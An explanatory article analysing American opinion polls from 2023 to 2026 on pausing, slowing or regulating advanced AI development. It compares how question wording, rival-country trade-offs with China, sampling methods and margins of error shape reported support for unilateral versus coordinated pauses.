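# Public opinion on unilateral and internationally coordinated AI pauses

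## Kinds of AI pause and kinds of poll question

An AI pause is a halt to the development of AI systems more capable than today's, either for a set time or until some condition holds. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Pollsters began asking about it almost immediately and still do, mostly in the United States. When the question is simply whether there should be a pause, most respondents tend to be in favour. Many questions, however, mention a drawback of caution, usually that China would take the lead, or concern action together with other countries. Support for "a pause", for "rules even if China gets ahead" and for "a pause if China pauses too" are separate findings, because a person can hold one of these views without the others. Campaigners, companies and officials often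 quote them as a single verdict.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to pace AI development. By September, heads of leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up, and President Donald Trump objected that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). Several national polls appeared around the same time. One, by Politico, asked the public about nearly the same tradeoff Trump had raised. It found that Americans were split on slowing down at the risk of falling behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (quoted in Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

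### Unilateral, conditional and coordinated pauses

A unilateral pause is one that a single country adopts whatever its rivals do. A conditional pause is one that a country adopts or keeps only if named rivals do the same. A coordinated pause is one that several countries undertake together, usually by agreement and with some means of checking compliance.

Conditional and coordinated pauses are easy to confuse. A government can announce without negotiating that it will pause if a rival does, and it gives up nothing if the rival refuses. A coordinated pause requires a signed agreement first. Both depend on knowing what the other side is doing, which is hard to monitor in data centres.

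A pause also differs from regulation, under which development continues subject to rules. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that argues for stricter control of AI, describes both options. (A topline lists a poll's questions in their exact words, with the overall percentages.) Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. Under a "ban", which is effectively a pause, nobody could legally build anything more powerful than existing systems until further research had proved it safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous but could not agree on the basics of what "pause" meant. They did more or less agree on what a successful one would involve, and their scheme combines a pause with regulation. Governments would ban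 frontier models, such as those trained with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4, while smaller models would stay legal or come under an agency like the one that approves drugs.

Slowing down is a third kind of proposal, though headlines often confuse it with stopping. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered the two as separate options, and 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Adding these figures to report 77% support for a pause would include the 47% who could have chosen a halt but did not. When the options are not exclusive, respondents can endorse both. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, found 64% of American adults in favour of an "immediate pause" on advanced AI and 73% in favour of "slow, heavily regulated"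 development. If every respondent saw both items, at least 37% must have agreed with both.

A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks, covers less than a pause and usually has no end date. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in Congress contains both. According to Common Dreams, it would outlaw superintelligent systems and separately halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. A voter might well want only one of these, and pollsters could not tell which from a single question about the whole bill.

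### How a mutual pause becomes a unilateral one

*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, satirises the way people confuse unilateral and negotiated pauses in argument. A supporter proposes that America negotiate an agreement with China, transparent and enforceable on both sides, and the opponent answers, "We can't unilaterally pause AI!" The supporter explains again, then tries to guess the real objection. If China would refuse to sign, the supporter says, America should still make the offer and prepare a framework, in case an alarming incident changes minds in both governments. If China might sign and then cheat, each side could monitor the other's data centres, less intrusively than nuclear inspectors have worked in the past. If the worry is that AI's benefits are too great to give up, the supporter replies that the two governments could agree in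 advance on a red line that would start the pause and green lines for winding it down, and that existing chatbots would keep running because only the training of new systems would slow. The opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses.

Alexander gives the opponent no good arguments, so the dialogue does not test the case against a pause. But the objections that the supporter has to supply are real, and they apply to different proposals. The objection that China would race ahead counts against a unilateral pause but has little force against a conditional one, which would end as soon as China carried on developing AI. The fear of cheating counts against conditional and coordinated pauses, and the loss of AI's benefits counts against any pause.

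Alexander also quotes advocates to show that almost nobody is asking for a unilateral pause. PauseAI, an activist group, wants a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known proponent of a halt, writes that the aim is for enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop that no country would put itself at a disadvantage by doing so. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a round of pause protests, describes a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and an international pause follows. An advocate could still prefer a treaty and think that an American halt alone would be better than nothing, since it would slow the field as a whole. But the pause these campaigners describe is conditional, and most polls about "a pause" leave out the conditions.

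### Three kinds of question

A no-rival question asks about a pause without mentioning other countries. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, Verasight told 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025 that some experts had proposed "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until stronger regulations existed. It then asked, "Do you support or oppose this idea?" The wording does not specify whether the pause would be unilateral, conditional or coordinated, so each respondent has to assume one of these or leave the matter open.

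A trade-off question presents a rival's gain as a consequence of caution. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll that made American voters choose. The cautious option was stricter rules for AI, "even if it means potentially losing America's lead in AI development", in the firm's summary. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News question that set a careful approach against rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". The cautious option in both polls is rules or care, so choosing it does not endorse a halt. Gallup's question about safety rules versus speed of development is not a trade-off question in this sense, because its options don't mention a rival, which makes the choice much easier.

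In a joint-action question, the pollster asks about pausing or setting limits together with other countries, or on condition that they take part. For example, in a June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked whether respondents supported or opposed the United States "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI". Because the question is about standards, even a large majority in favor would not show support for a coordinated pause. Respondents first read an argument from each side, including opponents' warning that China would carry on without restrictions, so the question also presented a trade-off.

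A person's answers to different questions about a pause can be consistent even when nobody could infer one answer from another. For example, a teacher might tell Verasight that she favours a pause because she assumes everyone would stop, change her mind when told that China would continue, and still welcome a treaty. Her neighbour might think AI so dangerous that America should stop whatever China does, and accept the drawbacks stated in a trade-off question. He might still oppose a treaty because he doubts that Beijing would comply. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans do not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. A retired officer might oppose a pause when the question does not mention a rival, because he thinks of China anyway, but support one that also bound China.

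Another problem with trade-off questions is that they assume the United States has a lead to lose. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June 2026 which country was more advanced in AI, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, and a third were not sure. Someone who believes China is already ahead may find the threat of losing America's lead weak, and may choose caution for that reason without weighing the trade-off.

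### How to read a poll

A poll represents a whole country most reliably when it uses a random sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. For its May 2026 poll, Fox News drew 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file; 744 were interviewed by telephone and 258 answered online after receiving a text, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). AP-NORC, the polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago, uses a standing panel whose members NORC recruits by probability methods, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers. YouGov (2026) describes its panel this way, and the AI Policy Institute conducted its June survey over web panels. Volunteers cost less and answer faster, but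 people who sign up for online surveys may think about technology somewhat differently from other people.

Pollsters try to correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily than others. Suppose a sample has 600 women and 400 men, in a country with equal numbers of each, and that 70% of the women and 50% of the men support a pause. The raw result is 62%. If each woman counts as 0.83 of a person and each man as 1.25, the two groups count equally and the result is 60%. The AI Policy Institute weighted by gender, race, education, age, vote in the 2024 presidential election, and whether respondents had passed attention checks. Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster has measured, so it would not fix an error caused by, for example, an unmeasured difference in curiosity about computers between the volunteers and everyone else.

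The margin of error covers only the error from random sampling. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is wide enough to include the true figure in about 95 samples out of 100. In a Fox poll of 1,002 voters, 51% favoured coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49% favoured acting independently. The formula gives a margin of 3.1 points on each share, in line with the ±3 that Fox reported. The margin on the gap between the shares is wider, because a respondent who moves from one answer to the other lowers one share and raises the other. For two answers in the same poll, the margin on the gap is 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n), which here comes to 6.2 points. The true gap could therefore be anything from an 8-point lead for coordination to a 4-point lead for acting independently, so the poll does not show which side is ahead.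 Margins are wider still for subgroups, reaching nearly 6 points on each share for a subgroup of 300 people.

Weighting also widens the margin of error. The AI Policy Institute reports ±4.2 points on 1,007 respondents, where the simple formula gives ±3.1, and AP-NORC reports ±2.9 on 2,140, where it gives ±2.1. Purely random samples of about 540 and 1,140 people would have the same margins. For opt-in panels, the margin is only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that respondents were chosen at random, which they were not.

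Question wording can change a poll result much more than sampling does. A support-or-oppose question asks respondents to judge one proposal on its own, while a forced choice asks them to pick between two stated positions, so the result depends heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 63% chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation at all, but 21% chose the same ban when the alternative was regulatory guardrails. The same respondents answered both questions during the same two days.

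Respondents also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, particularly when they have no settled opinion, and agree-or-disagree items are the most prone to this. In that June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it, which appears to be a kind of pause. An off switch for the most powerful systems drew even more support. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* counts eight other framings in the same survey, none of them agree-or-disagree, in which support for federal oversight ran from 59% to 78%. The items differ in substance, so the tendency to agree may explain only part of the difference. A fair test would put the opposite statement to a second group and compare the answers.

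The "not sure" share is easy to overlook because headlines leave it out. On Verasight's pause question, 67% were in favour, 16% were against and 17% were not sure. A writer who left out the undecided could truthfully report that about 80% of those with an opinion favoured a pause. On the AI Policy Institute's question about shared standards, 19% chose "not sure". Fox's two answers on coordination, 51% and 49%, add up to 100%, but some of those respondents would presumably have chosen "not sure" if offered it.

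## American support for a pause when rivals are not mentioned

In spring 2023, soon after the open letter appeared, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", and 69% supported it. Since then, polls that did not mention other countries have found support ranging from 21% to 67%. Opinion may have shifted in those three years, but most of the variation comes from the alternative to a pause that each poll offered.

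### YouGov's thousand technology leaders

YouGov told its respondents that a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter calling for the pause and feared "profound risks to society and humanity", but not that anyone disagreed. Critics objected that this would push people towards support, and that a fair question would have included a statement from each side. The objection is strongest for respondents who had never thought about the matter, probably a large share in the spring of 2023, because they had no other evidence to go on.

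YouGov then ran another poll with three framings of the question. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that set out to replicate the earlier result, reported that 58% to 61% supported the pause and 19% to 23% opposed it. Support was 60% under the framing that included a short statement of opposition. The critics were only partly right, because support fell well short of 69% under all three framings, including one that cited more than a thousand signatories. Something besides the famous names, perhaps the sample or the surrounding questions, must explain much of the drop.

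Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults its own version of the question in April 2023. Its researchers wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and briefly explained why others disagreed. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online pool of volunteers. Because people who join such pools differ from the general public, the researchers modelled how answers varied with traits such as age, sex, race, income, education and party, then weighted each group by its share of the population. They estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

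The researchers concluded that support was robust across framings. Supporters did outnumber opponents in every version and subgroup they examined, but the size of the majority is much less certain, because support ranged from 51% to 69% in polls taken within weeks of one another. Some of the gap may come from the neutral answer, which people with a mild leaning could choose instead of taking a side. But excluding everyone who took no side hardly closes the gap. Among the rest, 67% backed the pause in Rethink Priorities' poll, compared with 74% in YouGov's version with an opposing statement.

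Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose the pause, and the oldest respondents were the most supportive. Views on the pause did not clearly differ by party, although Democrats in the same poll were more supportive than Republicans of a federal agency to regulate AI. Rethink Priorities suggested that some respondents had pictured companies pausing voluntarily, which would not raise the usual dispute over the size of government. The question did not specify whether the pause would be voluntary or what other countries would do.

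It is unclear how firmly people held these views. In the same survey, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and only 4% picked it as the likeliest cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. More respondents expected AI to do good than expected it to do harm. The researchers cautioned that a poll on such an unfamiliar subject might collect "pseudo-opinions", meaning answers that people make up on the spot.

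### Pauses with an end condition

By 2025 pollsters had mostly dropped the six-month term and asked about a pause that would last until some condition was met. Verasight's self-sponsored poll, run from 30 July to 4 August 2025, asked about a pause until stronger regulations were in place. It found 67% in favour (36% strongly and 31% somewhat) and 5% strongly opposed. Verasight recruited part of its panel by mailing and texting people at random, which makes its sample somewhat better than one made up only of volunteers.

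Verasight's wording has a milder form of the fault that critics found in YouGov's. It attributes the proposal to "some experts" and mentions no experts who oppose it. The condition also ties the pause to regulation, so a respondent who cares mainly about regulation could back the pause as a way of getting it and be counted as a supporter of halting AI.

The Future of Life Institute's figure of 64% support for an immediate pause comes from a survey of 2,000 adults that the firm Bryson Gillette conducted by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The condition here was proof of safety, which is much harder to meet than new regulation. Respondents had more to read than in any of the other polls. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that they read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals at a wide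 range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best people at nearly all of them. They also judged lists of benefits and risks, and 60% considered competing with other countries a good reason to develop expert-level AI. The pause item itself named no rival, but support reached 64% even though rivalry had come up in the survey. The descriptions may have raised support, since they mentioned critics' warnings of "extreme risks" and a possible jump to superhuman AI within weeks.

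Bryson Gillette also scored respondents on how well they could tell what AI can already do. Among the 15% of adults with low scores, a pause was the second most popular approach, behind heavily regulated development. Yet 39% of this group supported unrestricted development, making it one of the groups most open to that approach. These views conflict, so they can't both be firm. A tendency to agree with any proposal in a survey question would produce this pattern, though the figures are rough because there were only about 300 low scorers.

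High scorers were the most alarmed, with 79% calling the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48% of low scorers. But their three favourite approaches were all forms of regulation, led by rules like those for pharmaceuticals. The pause was not among the top three for Democrats, Republicans or independents either. A majority of respondents supported the pause, so many of its supporters preferred another approach.

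### A ban, guardrails or no regulation

The AI Policy Institute measured that preference directly in its June 2026 survey by asking respondents to compare no regulation, guardrails and a temporary ban, two at a time.

| Choice offered | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
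| Ban or guardrails | 21–66 | 26–64 | 18–69 | 19–66 |

Percentages choosing each option, in the order named; the rest were not sure.

Guardrails beat both the ban and no regulation, and the ban beats no regulation. The simplest explanation is that most voters want something between the ban and no regulation, and when a poll doesn't offer guardrails, most of them choose the ban because it is closer to what they want.

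The size of this effect can be estimated from the published figures. Suppose that the 21% of voters who chose the ban over guardrails also chose it over no regulation, as most of them surely did. The other 79% then consisted of 42% of all voters who chose the ban over no regulation, 17% who chose no regulation, and 20% who were undecided. Two-thirds of the ban's support against no regulation therefore came from people who did not choose it over guardrails. Even without that assumption, at least 29% of voters must have chosen both the ban over no regulation and guardrails over the ban, because 63% made the first choice and 66% made the second, which adds up to 129%.

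The AI Policy Institute similarly interprets the 63% more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition. Responses to its questions on local data centres followed a similar pattern. Respondents preferred banning the centres to allowing them without AI rules by 57% to 21%, but when the centres came with guardrails, support for a ban fell to 38%, and 47% would allow them. The data-centre ban kept two-thirds of its support when a middle option was offered, compared with one-third for the ban on more powerful AI. Some people evidently oppose data centres for reasons that safety rules would not address, and far fewer seem to feel that way about more powerful AI.

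When a question asks only whether people support or oppose a pause, many respondents will compare the pause with the present situation as they see it. If they think the industry has few rules, a pause is the only action on offer. The results from Verasight (67%), the Future of Life Institute (64%) and the AI Policy Institute (63%) are within four points of each other. That may be a coincidence, but it would also follow if all three sets of respondents were in effect comparing a pause with doing nothing.

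More than a fifth of voters may want a halt, however. The guardrails in the question had to address extreme risks, including AI systems "evading human control", and respondents were given no reason to doubt that this could be done. Advocates of a pause would reply that nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails, which is why they want a pause. Someone who feared losing control of AI could choose guardrails on the assumption that they would work, and might choose differently on hearing that they might fail. The AI Policy Institute also did not offer all three policies at once, and it had asked about loss of control over AI and about foreign competitors earlier in the questionnaire, so respondents had both in mind when they answered these items.

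The size of the partisan gap depends on the question at least as much as overall support does. The institute's report describes partisan differences as negligible and gives 11 points, on export controls, as the widest gap in the study. But Democrats and Republicans were 17 points apart on the choice between a ban and no regulation, and eight points apart when guardrails were the alternative. They were almost identical on whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show control of it, with 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreeing that they should.

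### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters ran surveys soon after the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Public First, a London firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Asked to choose, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that its development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. About a fifth chose neither. These figures come from *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a wire report by the Turkish agency Anadolu, published in The Express Tribune.

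That is a clear lead for a pause but not a majority, and it is well below Verasight's 67%. The way the question was asked probably explains much of the difference. Public First gave respondents a reason to oppose a pause, the benefits of advanced AI, while Verasight gave none. Public First's pause also had no end condition, at least in the wire report's summary, and respondents had to agree that AI was "good enough", which implies that it needs no further improvement. Someone who hopes for better medical AI but wants it built safely would be uncomfortable with either answer. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, by contrast, the alternative to the ban was having no rules, which few people support.

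Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% backed the pause, compared with 44% of those who voted for Donald Trump. That gap is larger than the margin of error, which would be just under six points if each group had about 600 members. Trump voters showed this much support even though Trump was dismissing the warnings at the time. Overall, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted to halt its development, so fear of catastrophe was not enough by itself to produce a majority for a pause.

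Two other pollsters offered a slower pace as a separate answer. In *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, CBS News summed up its poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most of them worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac's poll, released on 30 September, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until safety could be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the two other options or gave no answer.

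Quinnipiac asked what AI companies "in the U.S." should do, so respondents who chose to stop came closer to endorsing a unilateral pause than those in most other polls, although the options for stopping and slowing did not mention rivals. The 30% who chose to stop is close to the 21% who preferred the AI Policy Institute's ban to guardrails. We would expect a somewhat higher figure, because having experts evaluate a system is an easier condition to meet than having research prove it safe, and Quinnipiac's respondents did not have to support making anything illegal. The two results suggest that between a fifth and a third of Americans prefer a halt when they can choose something milder.

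A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of respondents favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. The share in favour was almost three times the share who would choose to stop development.

### "Too fast" does not mean "stop"

Majorities also tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, which is a different question from whether to pause it, though the percentages are similar. In the AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September 2026, which Labow reported, 64% of adults said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 25% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In February, 63% said so in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds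 of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), while 19% were content with the pace, 2% wanted it to be faster and 16% were unsure.

These questions ask whether AI is moving too fast, but not what should be done about it. A person who thinks it is might want a halt, slower development, stricter rules, more help for workers who lose their jobs, or no government involvement at all. Quinnipiac's figures give the best indication of how such people divide when they have to choose a remedy. Of those who chose either to stop or to slow down, about three in five chose to slow down.

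People who say AI is moving too fast may not be objecting to the systems that a pause would cover. The Economist/YouGov respondents were mostly concerned about the economy and jobs, and existing AI can disrupt work without any new model. Fox News asked about the "use" of AI, not its development. Its *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, three in ten thought the pace was right and 6% thought it was too slow. Halting the training of more powerful models would do little for a voter who objects to the chatbot that has replaced her doctor's receptionist.

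Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported another result about speed, from a May 2025 Harris poll. In it, 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% chose quick development, even if it led to mistakes along the way. The wording favours the slow option because few people like mistakes, and the shares add up to 100%, so the result doesn't show how many people were undecided. The question gave delay as the drawback of going slowly but didn't mention another country getting ahead, and the slow option didn't involve a halt.

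Democrats and Republicans differ more on whether AI is developing too quickly than they do on a pause in some polls. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. Harris and Trump voters differed by 14 points on a pause in Politico's poll. Fox News found a partisan gap in the same direction on the speed of AI development, and also found that women and people over 65 were more likely than men and people under 30 to say AI was moving too fast.

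It is less clear how much this matters to voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a Democrat whose failed bid for Congress the AI industry had opposed. Half of them said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues when they were asked which they cared about. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, however, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. Voters' opinions about a pause may become firmer.

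### Has support changed since 2023?

The apparent trend in support depends on which polls are compared. Support appears to fall from 69% in YouGov's 2023 poll to 48% in Politico's September 2026 poll, but to rise from 51% in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll to 67% in Verasight's 2025 poll.

| Date | Poll | People asked | Form of the question | For a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause, a thousand signatories cited | 69% |
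| Spring 2023 | YouGov, later poll | Adults | Three framings, one with an opposing statement | 58–61% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Leaders on both sides, neutral answer offered | 51% |
| July–August 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults | Until stronger regulations exist | 67% |
| September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults | Until safety is proven, one of several approaches | 64% |
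| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or guardrails | 21% |
| September 2026 | Politico, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults | Pause, or continue for the benefits | 48% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | Stop, among four options | 30% |

The table can't show whether support has changed over time. That would require asking the same question of the same kind of sample at different times, and no two rows meet that condition. Support also varied as much between polls taken at about the same time as between years. In spring 2023 alone, it ranged over 18 points, nearly as much as the 21 points between the first YouGov poll and Politico's. In June 2026, it ranged over 42 points among the same respondents.

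The evidence that a party divide has grown has the same weakness. Rethink Priorities found no difference by party in 2023, while Politico found a 14-point gap in 2026. Republicans may well have become less supportive of a pause in the meantime, since a Republican president had sided with faster development. But Rethink Priorities compared people by party and Politico compared them by 2024 vote, and in the June 2026 survey the gap ranged from one point to 17 depending on the wording.

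Pollsters have repeated a few related questions and got similar answers. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In Fox News polling, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023. This stability makes a sharp rise or fall in support for a pause somewhat less likely, but the six months between the Quinnipiac polls is a short time, and distrust of regulators could lead voters either to support a pause or to oppose any government action.

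Even a question repeated word for word would have changed its meaning, because a pause in spring 2023 would have held AI at about the level of GPT-4, while a pause in September 2026 would have held it at systems that could do a day's skilled work on their own. A person could consistently have opposed a pause in 2023, when AI could still do rather little, and supported one three years later because AI could now do enough. Politico's respondents chose a position close to this later view when they called AI "good enough".

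## American support when the price is falling behind China

Since 2024, pollsters have asked Americans about versions of President Trump's objection that a slowdown would benefit China. About 80% choose caution in some polls, while the public is split in Politico's polling. The results differ partly because "caution" can mean anything from careful development to a slower pace, and almost never means a pause.

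### What the pollsters asked

In late June 2024 the AI Policy Institute interviewed 1,040 Americans and shared the results with TIME. Respondents chose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and going ahead with AI "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach. But that approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so respondents who feared China above all also had a good reason to choose it.

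The institute also found that half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage in AI to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and aggressive testing. Another 23% wanted to build as fast as possible and outpace China. The first option assumes an American lead and uses it to restrain other countries, which is close to the opposite of a unilateral pause, so the 50% does not measure support for American restraint.

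Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological rivalry between states. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed at the expense of rules and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents. The answer options did not mention rival countries, so the result serves as a baseline for the questions that name China.

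In December, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters what the "top priority" of American AI policy should be, rotating the order of two answers. Eighty percent chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations". According to Balara, majorities in every group favoured careful development, though men, Republicans, conservatives and voters aged 65 and over were more likely to favour rapid advancement than women, Democrats, liberals and voters under 30.

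Fox did not tell voters that caution would mean losing the country's lead, but two pollsters raised that possibility in the spring of 2026. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) covers an online survey of 1,000 registered voters by the pollster Scott Rasmussen. He asked which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing "strict government regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Among the respondents, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation, and 23% were not sure.

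Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters a month later. It reported that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, but its public article gives no percentage. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, though more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The firm had found a similar result in March 2025, when a majority of 2,299 voters backed stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive abroad.

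The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from the June 2026 survey, reports a milder version of this question. The institute first told respondents that some leaders in the executive branch wanted to help American companies innovate quickly and "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while other officials feared that unreviewed models could endanger national security. Asked to choose between two policies, 69% preferred more safety review before release, and 19% preferred avoiding new review requirements and helping companies move fast. Democrats chose review by 74% to 18% and Republicans by 62% to 23%.

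Americans split on a September 2026 question that came closest to asking about a halt, because Politico asked them to weigh a slower pace, and not just care or rules, against the chance of falling behind. Politico added, in a passage that Goddard quotes, that many people, "particularly President Donald Trump's voters", also prioritized keeping a lead over other countries.

### Why the results run from 80% to an even split

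| Date | Poll | Cautious option | How a rival entered the question | Cautious–fast | Cautious share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute, in TIME | Careful, controlled approach | Speed would make America first | 75% in each party | n/a |
| 2025 | Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules | Not at all | 80–9 | 90% |
| December 2025 | Fox News | Careful development | Speed would keep the lead over China | 80–19 | 81% |
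| March 2026 | Napolitan News Service | Strict regulation | Strict rules might let China lead | 43–33 | 57% |
| April 2026 | Change Research | Stricter rules | Rules might cost the lead | Majority | n/a |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Safety review before release | Some leaders want to stay ahead | 69–19 | 78% |
| September 2026 | Politico, in Goddard | Slowing down | Slowing might mean falling behind | Split | n/a |

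The last column leaves out respondents who took no side, whose share ranged from 1% in Fox's poll to 23% in Napolitan's.

The polls differed most in what respondents had to accept. Hardly anyone opposes care in itself. Fox mentioned America's lead only as the reward for speed, so a voter could choose its careful option while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway. Politico attached the possible loss of that lead to the cautious choice itself, so anyone who chose to go slower had at least read about it. Napolitan did the same, and its cautious side also fell well short of 80%. Change Research also attached the loss to caution but still found a majority for it. Without the percentage, that majority could be 51% or 70%, and the lower figure would be close to Napolitan's result.

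The cautious policy also varied between polls. Safety rules and safety review let development continue, and many people may think these measures would barely delay well-run companies, whereas a policy of slowing down delays development by definition. Napolitan's "strict" regulations also sound harsher than the existing rules that Gallup asked about keeping.

None of these pollsters presented falling behind China as certain. The polls that described it as a consequence of caution, including the two with the lowest support, qualified it with "might" or "potentially." Differences in certainty therefore cannot explain why support was higher in some polls than in others. The hedged wording does limit what any of the results can show, because a person may accept a risk of falling behind but not the certainty of it.

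The order of the options probably matters least. People answering online tend to lean slightly towards the first option they see, and people on the telephone towards the last they hear. Fox rotated its options, which cancels the effect, and the effect is too small to have erased a 61-point lead. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 questionnaire listed the fast option before safety review, and respondents still preferred review by 50 points. Order would matter more in a close result such as Politico's, where a shift of three or four points could change which side leads.

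The party split is harder to interpret because the wording changed with each poll. The AI Policy Institute found no gap in 2024, Gallup found a nine-point gap in 2025, and the institute found a 12-point gap in June 2026. By September Politico was singling out Trump's voters. The gap appears to have widened, and Trump's stance would be an obvious reason, but the 2024 question offered protection from terrorists and foreign enemies, which Republicans might be expected to like. Napolitan found Republicans more wary of light regulation than Democrats, by 48% to 42%. If each party supplied about a third of its sample, the margin of error on that difference is more than seven points, so the two parties may have been level.

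Older voters were among the most willing to press ahead in Fox's poll, yet in the AI Policy Institute's June survey 78% of those aged 65 and over chose safety review, compared with 55% of those under 35. Careless answers from younger members of an opt-in panel could account for some of the age gap in the institute's survey, since random clicking pulls a result towards an even split, though the institute's weighting should have reduced the effect. Another possibility is that older voters care most about national security and chose whichever option seemed to provide it, since Fox linked speed to the lead over China and the institute linked review to protection from cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. If so, a voter with the same views could appear cautious in one poll and supportive of the race in the other.

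### From accepting a lag to accepting a unilateral pause

Results near 80% invite an argument that goes well beyond what the pollsters asked. It says that most Americans accept falling behind China for the sake of safety, so they would accept a unilateral pause. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Most Americans choose caution when the price is falling behind China.
2. They understand that price, believe it and are willing to pay it.
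3. People who would pay it for safety rules would also pay it for a halt.
4. A unilateral pause would set America back no further than the lag they had in mind when they answered.

Conclusion: most Americans would accept a unilateral pause.

Most Americans choose caution if caution means care or review. Majority support for strict regulation is less certain. In Napolitan's survey, more respondents chose it than chose the fear of Chinese leadership in AI, but fewer than half did. Majority support for slowing down is doubtful, because Politico's results were split.

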